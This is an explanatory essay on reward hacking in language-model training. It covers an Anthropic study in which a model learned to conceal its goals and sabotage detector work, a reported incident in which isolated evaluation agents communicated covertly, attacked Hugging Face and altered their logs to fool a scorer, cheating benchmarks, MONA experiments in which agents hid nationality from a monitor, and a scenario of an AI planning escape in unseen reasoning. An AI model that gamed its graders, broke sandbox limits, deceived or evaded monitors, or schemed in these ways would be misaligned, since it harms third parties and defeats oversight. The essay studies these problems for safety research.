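The model learned to cheat, as the team expected. At about the same point in training, it began to do badly on tests of quite different behaviour. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, around half the time it reasoned about concealing them. When they asked it to help write a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It also cooperated with malicious people. The programming tasks had not rewarded any of these other behaviours.

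Stopping the model from cheating also stopped the misbehaviour from spreading. After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better. Adding a single line to the training prompt that told the model cheating was acceptable also helped. With suitable wording, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

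This technique, called *inoculation prompting*, helps separate the causes. The model earned reward for the same acts with and without the extra line, but learned very different things from them, so reward for cheating can't explain the spread alone. Plausibly, pretraining text links cheating against someone's wishes with other bad behaviour, and permission breaks that link. If so, the spread needed both the outcome reward and the link learned from text.

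The experiment can't show how much of the cheating in released models has this cause, because Anthropic told the model about the exploits and chose environments where they worked. An ordinary production run might have fewer weaknesses, and the model might not find them.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident involved all three kinds of cheating. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a string of characters called a flag. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and its creators believe many of the tasks are impossible.

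METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two investigators to OpenAI, and a researcher from Redwood Research joined them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

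The agents seem to have been looking more for how the test scored them than for answers. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate a valid flag for any task. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. They looked to records of other runs on Hugging Face for a way around this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed without attacking anyone.

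The same mistaken belief led to attempts at deception. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7% managed it in small experiments. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' written reasoning was always about fooling the automated scorer, not people. The agents learned what to fake from a paper they had read during the test.

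This is good evidence of what the agents were trying to do, although it has weaknesses. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them. Some copies uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. More importantly for the question of cause, the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The incident happened during an evaluation, so any reward that encouraged it must have come earlier.

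OpenAI searched its training records for earlier cases in which similar behavior had earned a reward. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and earned a reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a mock social network, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gained full control of the machine, changed the time and also earned a reward. This kind of probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the research model.

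The second case shows that even an accurate check can reward the wrong method when the task is broken. The post had the right time, so this was a forbidden success. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks but says it can't ensure that every task has an intended solution. When a task has none, honest attempts never pass, so any reward goes to a method that breaks the rules.

According to OpenAI, the unauthorised communication generalised from legitimate training, in which models learn to cooperate through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool found other channels during training. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, increased over one training run, while the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant. A better check for exploits might not have prevented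 the problem, because cooperation also helps with honest work.

The agents' surroundings also mattered. About 93% of the tasks they discussed on their main message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. The agents also influenced one another. One recognised that it shouldn't run code on Hugging Face's systems but did so after another agent posted "GO". Others read the same board but refused to take part.

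OpenAI's account makes it likely that rewards contributed to the incident, but doesn't prove it. The company knew what it was looking for and had tuned its monitors to find it. The rise in probing might partly reflect the model's growing skill, and OpenAI hasn't reported retraining the model without the suspect rewards. In early experiments, it also found that adding ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. Those additions don't alter what a model learned in training, so the setting strongly affected whether the model acted on any readiness to cheat that the rewards had produced.

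According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific reinforcement learning runs, and it expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

OpenAI is already expanding its use of graders that assess how a model did a task and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If a model is rewarded only for capturing the flag, it gets no credit for honestly reporting that the flag is out of reach.

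### Cheating rates in finished models

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

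Gray Swan defines cheating broadly to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. That may be carelessness about other people's property rather than an attempt to exploit a score, and the two could have different causes in training.

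The leading developers all train their models with reinforcement learning, yet the highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. So using outcome rewards doesn't determine how often a model cheats. Outcome rewards could still be a major cause if they make every model more likely to cheat and some developers offset this with better graders or safety training. We can't tell from the rates whether this happens, because the models also differ in size, pretraining data and much else that the developers don't disclose.

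The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the same problem in its own cybersecurity tests. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, AISI used an automated monitor to look for actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. Every model attempted to cheat in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

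More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often than less capable ones. AISI infers that the details of training, including training meant to make models behave well, have a large effect. This inference is reasonable, but AISI didn't compare versions of the same model with different training. The closest public comparison is still between DeepSeek's R1-Zero and the related model V3, but reinforcement learning wasn't the only difference between them.

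AISI also asked the models about what they had done, and the models described their cheating as wrong less than half of the time. Sometimes they acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding. A model that misunderstands the rules may need clearer instructions more than a different reward.

This evidence is not enough to determine what share of frontier cheating comes from outcome rewards. Outcome rewards clearly made particular exploits common in OpenAI's 2025 training run, and they probably helped produce the research model's habit of probing its environment. For the models in Gray Swan's and AISI's tests, the contribution of outcome rewards is unknown.

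### One behaviour, several motives

A developer could know exactly which acts had earned reward and still not know what the model was trying to achieve. This matters because two models that behave identically in training can behave differently afterwards.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats a model as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, meaning computations that influence its actions. Training strengthens a pattern if the actions it causes lead to reward. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result. These terms describe behaviour and don't assume that the network contains a separate part for each motivation.

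Suppose that a programming task has ten tests and one of them is wrong. A model that wants to write a correct program passes nine. A model can pass all ten if it hard-codes the answer to the faulty test, and it might do this for several reasons:

- A *fitness-seeker* wants reward itself, or something closely tied to whether training strengthens it.
- A *schemer* has some other long-term goal and seeks reward because doing well in training will help it gain influence later.
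- A *kludge* is a mixture of narrower drives, such as passing tests in programming tasks and sounding confident in conversation.

All three earn more reward than the model the developer wanted. If they behave identically, they earn the same reward, so reward underdetermines a model's motives as well as its methods.

Other considerations have to decide between equally favoured motives. A single goal that works everywhere may be simpler for a network to represent than a long list of drives, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. Many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, which makes schemers more likely if each goal has a similar chance. But a schemer has to work out that reward serves its goal, and training may favour models that skip this extra reasoning. Pretraining also affects which motives develop. Mallen and Shlegeris expect the most strongly rewarded motives to have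 an advantage but not always to prevail, since many current models finish training without trying some of the exploits that would increase their reward.

In January 2026, Mallen divided the first group further in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*. One kind of fitness-seeker wants reward for the whole episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. Another cares only about the return on its current action:

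G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ determines how much later rewards count. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every action's return equals the episode's reward. The two kinds of fitness-seeker then behave the same way throughout training. Mallen argues that the second kind might be safer, because it would be hard for a model to seize power with one action and the model would have less reason to coordinate its separate actions.

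A third kind seeks to keep influencing how the model behaves once it is in use, even if that means giving up reward now. Developers could look for the difference with an *honest test*, truthfully offering a model control of its own reward inside a sealed environment. A model that seeks reward should accept, while one that seeks lasting influence should refuse, because accepting might persuade the developers not to use it. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and if developers then train against what the test reveals, the model may learn to pass it.

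The Hugging Face agents are hard to place in this scheme. They reasoned constantly about the scorer, as a fitness-seeker would. But some volunteered for experiments that would gather information for the others and were likely to ruin their own runs, which is odd for an agent that only wants a high score on its own task. This isn't conclusive, because many of the volunteers may have thought they had already lost their chance of passing. Some of the agents that refused to join called the attack unethical. A mixture of drives, including a trained habit of helping other agents, fits these observations at least as well as a single desire for reward.

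A faulty reward could also change what a model believes instead of what it wants. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a model that learns to hard-code answers because it concludes that the developers want it to. Such a model should stop if the developers convince it that they don't, while a model that wants to pass tests might continue. Some of AISI's models may have had such a mistaken belief. Most of the Hugging Face agents probably didn't, because their instructions ruled out other routes to the flag and they discussed at length how to get around that restriction.

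### Does reward have to become the goal?

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against expecting models to want reward. In Turner's view, reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it. A cleaning robot rewarded for picking up rubbish may develop a habit of grabbing rubbish when it sees some, without wanting reward or even knowing that reward exists. If the robot has never tampered with its reward counter, training has never strengthened tampering, and the robot may have no inclination to start.

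This objection concerns one prediction about motives. It doesn't weaken the argument that outcome rewards reinforce unapproved methods, because a habit of editing test files is a problem whether or not the model wants reward. It does affect how far we should expect the problem to extend, because a local habit may disappear when the developer fixes the exploit, whereas a model that wants reward has a reason to look for another exploit.

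Mallen and Shlegeris accept that training can produce collections of habits, which they would class as kludges. But they argue that such habits work badly in unfamiliar tasks, where training strengthens patterns that can work out what will earn reward. Reward-seeking had the same advantage in the *Physics of RL* simulations. Mallen and Shlegeris compare it with how language models learn general rules of language instead of memorising every text.

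They concede, however, that developers may use only a few kinds of reward, such as tests and one judging model, in which case a separate drive for each could earn nearly as much. The order of events could also matter more than their model allows. If a model gets caught using an exploit early in training, it may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. They think this dependence on history is plausible and would make their approach much less useful.

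There is now some evidence that models think about reward, which they must do, on Turner's account, before training can strengthen the habit. OpenAI says the Hugging Face agents often reasoned about how to satisfy the grader, and in 2025 its models wrote openly about fooling tests. But such reasoning doesn't show that reward has become a model's general goal, since people who only want to pass one exam also think about the examiner.

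A reader of Mallen and Shlegeris's post raised a different criticism, that their model leaves out reflection. A sufficiently capable system might think about its own motives and revise them, and its final goals might then owe little to what training rewarded. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge this possibility in the post but say that discussion of it is still speculative.

The behavioural selection model implies that rewarding steps instead of outcomes should make AIs less likely to want particular outcomes, because they gain less from wanting them. But Mallen and Shlegeris argue that schemers would do just as well as before, because they can produce whatever steps the overseer approves.

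## How rewarding approved steps restricts what is learned

Mallen and Shlegeris have in mind a reward that depends on an overseer's approval, but many step rewards don't. Researchers use the term "process reward" for two different scores:

- *Foresight approval* is an overseer's judgement of whether a step is a good idea, made without seeing how it turned out.
- An *outcome-derived step score* measures how often attempts succeed after taking the step.

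Premise 5 is that a reward for approved steps goes only to methods an overseer accepts. This can be true of foresight approval but is false of outcome-derived scores, because the steps of a working exploit lead to success and therefore score well.

### Scoring steps by their results

Human labels are expensive, so developers looked for ways to score steps automatically. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a method in which a model completes an unfinished solution to a mathematics problem several times. The latest step's score is the share of these completions, called *roll-outs*, that reach the right answer. In a cruder version, the score is 1 if any of them does. A later method, PRIME, skips the separate labelling stage. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), it derives step rewards from outcome labels and updates them using the policy's own attempts.

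Nobody judges the step itself in either method, although roll-outs supply more results to learn from. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that a learner without labels for individual steps can see every step but can tell whether it was valid only from the results.

Graders trained on the two kinds of label are also good at different things. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a grader trained on the team's roll-out scores was the best at picking a right answer from eight attempts. But on a test of finding mistakes in solutions, training on roll-out scores gave the worst results, even with the largest dataset, while training on human labels gave the best results with the smallest. *DuaShepherd* (2025) treats a step's correctness and its potential to reach the right answer as separate rewards, and labels its training data with both.

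In mathematics the two often agree, since a wrong step tends to spoil the answer. They can disagree completely in the programming puzzle. Suppose a policy passes 10% of the time from the start, and roll-outs give these chances of passing after each step:

| Route | Step | Chance of passing afterwards | Change | Careful overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Designs the right algorithm | 0.6 | +0.5 | Approves |
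| Honest | Implements it | 1.0 | +0.4 | Approves |
| Lookup table | Opens the test cases | 0.2 | +0.1 | Approves |
| Lookup table | Copies the expected outputs | 1.0 | +0.8 | Rejects |

Copying the expected outputs gets the highest possible roll-out score, and it improves the chance of passing more than any other step.

### Why the exploit stays optimal

The changes in the table are values of an *advantage function*. For a fixed policy μ, the advantage of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

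A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the expected reward if the policy takes that action and μ chooses all the later ones, and V is the expected reward if μ chooses at this step too. GRPO's advantage instead compares a whole response with the others in its group.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) that the advantage function of any policy μ can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best. The proof uses a known formula in which the total advantage that a policy π collects, on average, is J(π) − J(μ), where J is a policy's expected outcome reward. Since J(μ) is fixed, the policy that collects the most advantage also gets the most outcome reward.

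In the table, the changes on each route add up to 0.9, the final 1 minus the initial 0.1. The changes in a failed attempt add up to −0.1. The honest route and the lookup table therefore tie, and both score exactly 1 more than a failed attempt, as they do with an outcome reward. Step scores can thus speed up learning without changing its goal, which is useful to a developer with a sound grader. But if the grader has a weakness, the best exploit under the outcome reward is still the best under the step reward.

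Jia and colleagues also prove a broader result about learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts. If the recordings cover the relevant steps well enough, learning from total rewards is not much harder than learning from step rewards, because the extra data needed grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. This doesn't show that step rewards are redundant in general, because the theorem assumes that they add up to the outcome reward. That assumption fails when an overseer rejects a lookup table that passes the tests.

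The equivalence doesn't hold for the raw chance of passing, which is what Math-Shepherd estimates. Jia and colleagues construct a case in which a policy that maximises the sum of these chances falls at least a third of a point short of the best expected reward. A policy can collect points just by spending time in promising positions. Over ten steps, an approach that always has a 60% chance of passing collects 6 points. Another approach might appear to have only a 10% chance for nine steps, then take a last step that always works. It collects only 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 points, even though it passes every time. Rewarding the raw chance of passing also does nothing to discourage exploits, because a policy that copied the expected outputs at the first step would collect the full 10 points.

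### When step rewards change the best policy

A general condition comes from Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* At any point in an attempt, some actions keep open the highest expected outcome reward, and some keep open the highest total step reward. Proposition 5.1 in the paper states that every policy that is optimal for the step rewards is also optimal for the outcome if and only if, at every point,

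{best actions by step reward} ⊆ {best actions by outcome}

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left set is also in the right set. One way to meet the condition is to add a bonus to the reward for each change in some measure of progress. Over a whole attempt, the bonuses cancel out except for a starting value that the policy can't affect, so the best actions stay the same.

"Outcome" here means the recorded reward, so the condition protects exploits as well as good methods. Suppose that a lookup table passes a hard task 90% of the time and the best honest method passes 10% of the time. Copying the table's outputs is then the single best action by outcome, so any step reward that meets the condition must also make copying the best action. If the developer keeps the outcome reward and subtracts a penalty for copying, the penalty must be larger than 0.8 to favour the honest method, and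 a penalty that large violates the condition.

There is no conflict if the honest method and the cheating method both always pass. Both are then among the best actions by outcome, so rating the honest one higher doesn't violate the condition. Training on approval therefore has to give up recorded reward only where cheating works better than honest work, which is also where outcome rewards are most likely to produce cheating.

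Wu and colleagues tested the condition on small models that had to decide when to pay for more evidence and when to answer a question. Models rewarded only for the immediate progress from each action learned a short-sighted rule. The researchers then also credited each action with some of the later progress, multiplied by a discount factor for each step of delay. As they raised this factor from 0 to 1, the models switched from the short-sighted rule to the plan that was best for the outcome, at a value between 0.5 and 0.7.

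That task contained no exploit, so moving towards the outcome was an improvement. If an exploit had been the best plan for the outcome, the models would presumably have moved towards it. What a policy learns from step rewards therefore depends on both what each score measures and how much credit flows back from later steps.

### How MONA works

MONA, the Google DeepMind proposal, restricts both. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action with the highest expected return, G_t, which counts later rewards as well as the current one. MONA replaces G_t with

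r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward for the current step, and r_A is the approval reward, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. The optimisation is myopic because it ignores later rewards, but the approval is non-myopic because the overseer thinks ahead. An agent can still carry out a long plan, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer, much as in Christiano's approval-directed agents.

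To train a neural network this way, Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded attempt into single steps and add approval to each step's reward. They then train on each step as if it were a complete attempt, so a large reward at the end can't reinforce an action near the beginning. They also require that approval not depend on the observed consequences of an action. This rules out several automatic ways of scoring steps, and they include Math-Shepherd's in that group.

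Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper describes how rewarding approved steps changes an agent's incentives. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. When choosing an action, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive over all current and later states and rewards. An agent trained with MONA has one only over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof traces the causal paths from the action to its score. Later rewards aren't part of that score, so no path runs through them. But approval is part of it, so the agent still has an incentive to make a bad action look good to the overseer.

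MONA therefore targets *multi-step reward hacks*, which need at least two actions, none of which is enough alone. For example, a policy might write weak tests and later write a program that passes only those tests. Under MONA, the easy pass doesn't reinforce writing the weak tests. A *single-step reward hack* is one undesired action that earns a high reward. For example, a policy that can already see the expected outputs can write a lookup table in one step, and MONA still rewards this unless the overseer objects.

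### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Both methods used the same step rewards and differed only in how far back they credited later rewards to earlier steps.

In the first task, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. A fixed copy of Flash rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the program depended on the share of Flash's own tests it passed, with a penalty for length. Flash was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by instructing it to act as a bad programmer. They acknowledge that this may have affected what Flash explored.

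The experiment used ten agents for each method. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced high recorded rewards but poor programs, as measured by separate tests that the agents never saw. After about 500 updates, these agents typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, every test used a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. Agents trained with MONA had lower recorded rewards but wrote better programs, and their programs for this problem sorted the list. Agents in both groups had tried the exploit during training, so MONA's better results weren't just due to its agents never finding it.

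The overseer's ratings didn't prevent the exploit. Each trivial test was valid and correct, so it deserved full marks by the overseer's standard. The agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning also earned reward for approved steps, but they still learned the exploit because the easy pass at the end reinforced the tests that made it possible. So adding approval to ordinary training is not enough to make premise 5 true.

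In the second task, Flash summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers invented the applications so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

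The researchers ran each method five times. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned a reward above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. They had learned to pass on the information indirectly, in summaries that looked innocent. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. Their reward fell sharply, while the reward of the MONA agents, which had averaged about 0.4, was unaffected.

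The monitor probably didn't teach the agents to hide what they were doing. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agents still signalled it indirectly. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

In the third task, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent gets a point for every box, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. For approval, the researchers calculated how well a policy that did the task as intended would do from each position, and sometimes added random noise.

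Agents that optimised only one step ahead did the task properly, and the exploit became more common as agents looked further ahead. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed this pattern from the released data. Noisy approval made the most short-sighted agents worse at the task, but even with a lot of noise, some agents that looked a little further ahead performed well without cheating. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, agents could look further ahead before they began to cheat.

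The researchers derived approval from a policy that already behaved well, so this task provides little evidence about whether real overseers could give such approval. But it did allow a direct test of incentives. After the researchers used MONA to train an agent that always used the exploit, the agent switched to the intended behaviour, which shows that MONA can reverse an exploit an agent has already learned.

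### When roll-outs supply the approval

A fourth experiment tests the distinction between foresight approval and outcome-derived scores most directly. Farquhar and colleagues reused the loan task and MONA's one-step optimisation but changed the source of approval. A frozen model, one that training did not update, read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the summary's approval. This is essentially Math-Shepherd's procedure, in which another model finishes the task and the result determines the step's score.

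The exploit returned when the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide by nationality without being told it. Changing the nationality in the applications again changed the results. One-step optimisation had removed any incentive for the agent to cooperate with its own later decisions, but the agent could still get more reward by influencing the frozen model, because approval now depended on what that model did.

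Another measurement suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning starts with much the same exploit. At different points in training, the researchers gave the agents' summaries to a frozen model. Early on, the frozen model did nearly as well with them as the agents did. Later the agents did much better, so they had learned to write and read signals in a way that depended on both steps. Roll-outs with a frozen model remove the incentive for that coordination, but not for the simpler exploit that comes first.

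The original overseer checked only whether a summary mentioned nationality, so its approval gave almost no information about how useful the summary would be. Roll-outs gave the agent far more to optimise. The comparison therefore shows that approval based on outcomes can bring an exploit back, but it does not show that equally detailed approval given in foresight would have kept it away.

### How much approval can depend on results

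Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Basis for approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge the action |
| The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may count on an exploit that the overseer hasn't noticed |
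| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing an exploit |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Exploits that work in the simulator earn approval |
| The agent finishes the real task | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, because people can often evaluate a plan they couldn't have produced or carried out.

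The prediction market complicates the distinction between foresight and hindsight. In the loan task, traders might spot the hidden signal in a summary, correctly predict that it will lead to a high reward, and bid up the price. This approval would come before the outcome but still reward the exploit. Premise 5 therefore holds only if the overseer judges whether a method is acceptable, rather than just forecasting how well it will score.

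A theorem in the paper's appendix leads to the same conclusion. If approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect, MONA produces a policy that is optimal for the recorded reward. Farquhar and colleagues present this as proof that MONA can perform as well as ordinary reinforcement learning when the approval is good enough. But if the best policy for the recorded reward is an exploit, MONA with this approval will learn the exploit.

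### What MONA does not guarantee

When approval doesn't depend on outcomes, MONA removes the training incentive to set up an exploit that yields reward later. Farquhar and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee that the agent will never carry one out.

One reason is luck, since the first move of an exploit may also be the move that looks best on its own. In their example, an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with a total reward of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. Since a shorter horizon can lead to more reward, they can't straightforwardly prove that it rules out long exploits. They consider finding an exploit by luck much less dangerous than deliberately searching for one, because an agent is unlikely to stumble on a long exploit in the real world.

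A model may also have learned the habit earlier, in pretraining or a previous stage of training. In the test-writing task, the overseer rated trivial tests as highly as thorough ones, so if the model had written trivial tests from the start, MONA would not have trained it to stop. The always-cheating agent on the grid, by contrast, unlearned its exploit because the approval there favoured the intended behaviour. An agent might also cheat because of a goal or character it acquired elsewhere, even if nothing in its current training rewards cheating.

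MONA's protection also depends on how much work counts as one step. If a step is a whole day's work, an agent can set up and complete an exploit within that step, and the overseer has to notice it. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make steps small enough to evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than any single action that could do unacceptable harm. They warn that this could severely restrict a system far more capable than people, and nobody yet knows how small the steps would have to be.

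## How step approval fails and what it costs

Step approval works only if the overseer judges the steps well, however small they are. Training pushes the policy towards any step the overseer accepts, including steps the overseer would reject with more time or information. A weak outcome grader has the same problem, so the case for step approval depends partly on whether people can build approvers that are harder to exploit than outcome graders.

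### Exploiting the step grader

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a grader rewards plausible steps instead of valid ones, the policy can learn to sound right while getting worse at the task. Some recent experiments have produced much cruder failures.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, May 2026) compared two step graders built from the same 14-billion-parameter model and the same mathematical solutions. One learned from human labels that marked the first wrong step in each solution. The other learned without labels, from the probabilities that the original model gave to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step. The two seemed equally good at picking the best of eight solutions. Averaged over three sets of problems, the label-trained grader chose a correct solution 60.0% of the time and the label-free grader 60.1%.

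The researchers then trained policies using only the step scores as reward. With the label-trained grader, a general-purpose policy with 7 billion parameters collapsed after about 30 updates. It gave empty replies or a couple of line breaks, which the grader scored at about 0.65 out of 1. A policy of the same size specialised in mathematics collapsed within 50 updates.

With the label-free grader, the general-purpose policy lasted for about 100 updates before it learned to write one correct step and stop. When asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it split the equation into 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3 and stopped there. The grader scored this response 0.99. When the team trained a third grader on labels produced by the label-free one, the policy wrote its entire solution as a single long step.

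The way the step scores were combined probably encouraged this. The reward for a response was roughly its lowest step score, so adding a step could lower the reward but never raise it. A response with a single safe step therefore scored higher than a complete solution that contained a risky step.

Averaging the scores instead encourages policies to add steps. A solution with three good steps and one bad one averages 0.75, but adding 16 trivial correct steps raises the average to 0.95. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes policies that learned to add more and more steps when the average step score made up 40% of the reward. In another version, a learned grader judged the whole response and there were no rules about its format. The policy failed to solve the problem, then appended a different problem that was already solved, and the grader gave the response full marks.

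A solution that stops after a correct first step contains no mistakes, so a grader that checks only for correctness wouldn't penalize it. MONA's overseer is supposed to judge whether a step helps with the rest of the task, so it could mark down a solution that stops too early. But usefulness is harder to judge than correctness, and a model would have to evaluate most of the steps if there were millions of them.

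Step graders don't always fail like this. Gadetsky and colleagues saw no exploitation of the label-free grader by two policies that specialised in mathematics, over three full training runs each. Both policies also became more accurate than copies trained on correct final answers, averaging 47.3% against 43.2% over three benchmarks for the smaller model and 54.3% against 52.6% for the larger. Worryingly, the test on fixed solutions didn't predict which grader would resist exploitation during training.

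DeepSeek avoided learned graders on reasoning tasks partly because of such exploitation. *DeepSeek-R1* also cites the computing resources needed to retrain them and the added complexity of the training pipeline. These reasons apply equally to learned graders of final answers, so they are objections to learned graders in general, not to judging steps. DeepSeek did use learned rewards for general requests in the last stage of training R1, the successor to R1-Zero, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 updates, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

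### Are bad steps easier to spot?

The MONA paper responds that people can judge a single action more easily than a long plan. A single action offers fewer ways to tamper with the evaluation, and an agent following a long plan can use its early moves to reach situations no human has seen.

Some mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant table, and an inattentive overseer approves a click on the menu. At the next step, the overseer can see the history and approve going back. The agent wastes a click but still books the table.

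This is a practical argument, not a proof, because a bad step may not look bad. The trivial tests in the MONA experiment looked fine one at a time. A single step can also contain a complete exploit. Some agents in that experiment wrote programs with a separate rule for each test case, and a penalty on program length, rather than an overseer spotting the exploit, made this unrewarding.

Researchers could test the argument by showing reviewers the same exploits one step at a time and as finished work, then comparing how many they catch. The result probably depends on the exploit. A command that overwrites a test file is obvious on its own, but a slightly biased summary may look suspicious only next to a hundred others.

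### Thinking that the overseer doesn't see

A step can also be good while the thinking behind it is not. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, considers an AI that designs cheaper lidar, the laser sensors some cars use to measure distance. The AI thinks for a while, prints a proposed step, carries it out and thinks again. Supporters of step approval say the printouts let us see what the AI is doing.

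Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that each printout is the outcome of a process nobody can see. The AI could spend its thinking time planning an escape and then print whatever helps the plan. Nothing in the scheme ensures that the printouts show all of the AI's thinking, though people might hope they do.

The AI could try to escape without ever having been rewarded for trying. Training encourages it to break goals into subgoals, invent strategies, predict how an auditor will react and identify what information it lacks, because these abilities improve its proposals. If the AI has also picked up a long-term goal of its own by generalising from its rewards in a way nobody intended, it has most of what it needs to pursue that goal, and could start with a proposal that looks reasonable.

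Byrnes's complaint about hope was a first reaction, prompted largely by Ought's essay. Byrnes came to a different view of the proposal after a long exchange with Holden Karnofsky, who had taken the idea mainly from Christiano. In *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, Karnofsky makes the much more modest claim that if training doesn't specifically reinforce unintended behaviour, "there's a chance we won't get it". At worst, he says, training reinforces a habit of producing work that looks better than it is. Byrnes accepts that this habit alone is unlikely to produce an AI that escapes human control.

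During the exchange, Byrnes also found a gap in the modest claim. Suppose the AI has unmonitored internet access while it thinks. It hacks into a website to read a paywalled textbook on reducing manufacturing costs, then proposes to list the existing types of lidar and estimate what each costs to make. The auditor likes the proposal, and the update reinforces the hacking that improved it. Byrnes sees a gradual progression from downloading free articles to guessing a password to stealing money.

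Karnofsky replied that this example doesn't match the procedure he had in mind. Auditors would pick a step at random, have the AI generate some alternatives, question it closely about its reasoning and train it on which alternative they preferred. They could stop it from using a browser or other tools while it generated those alternatives.

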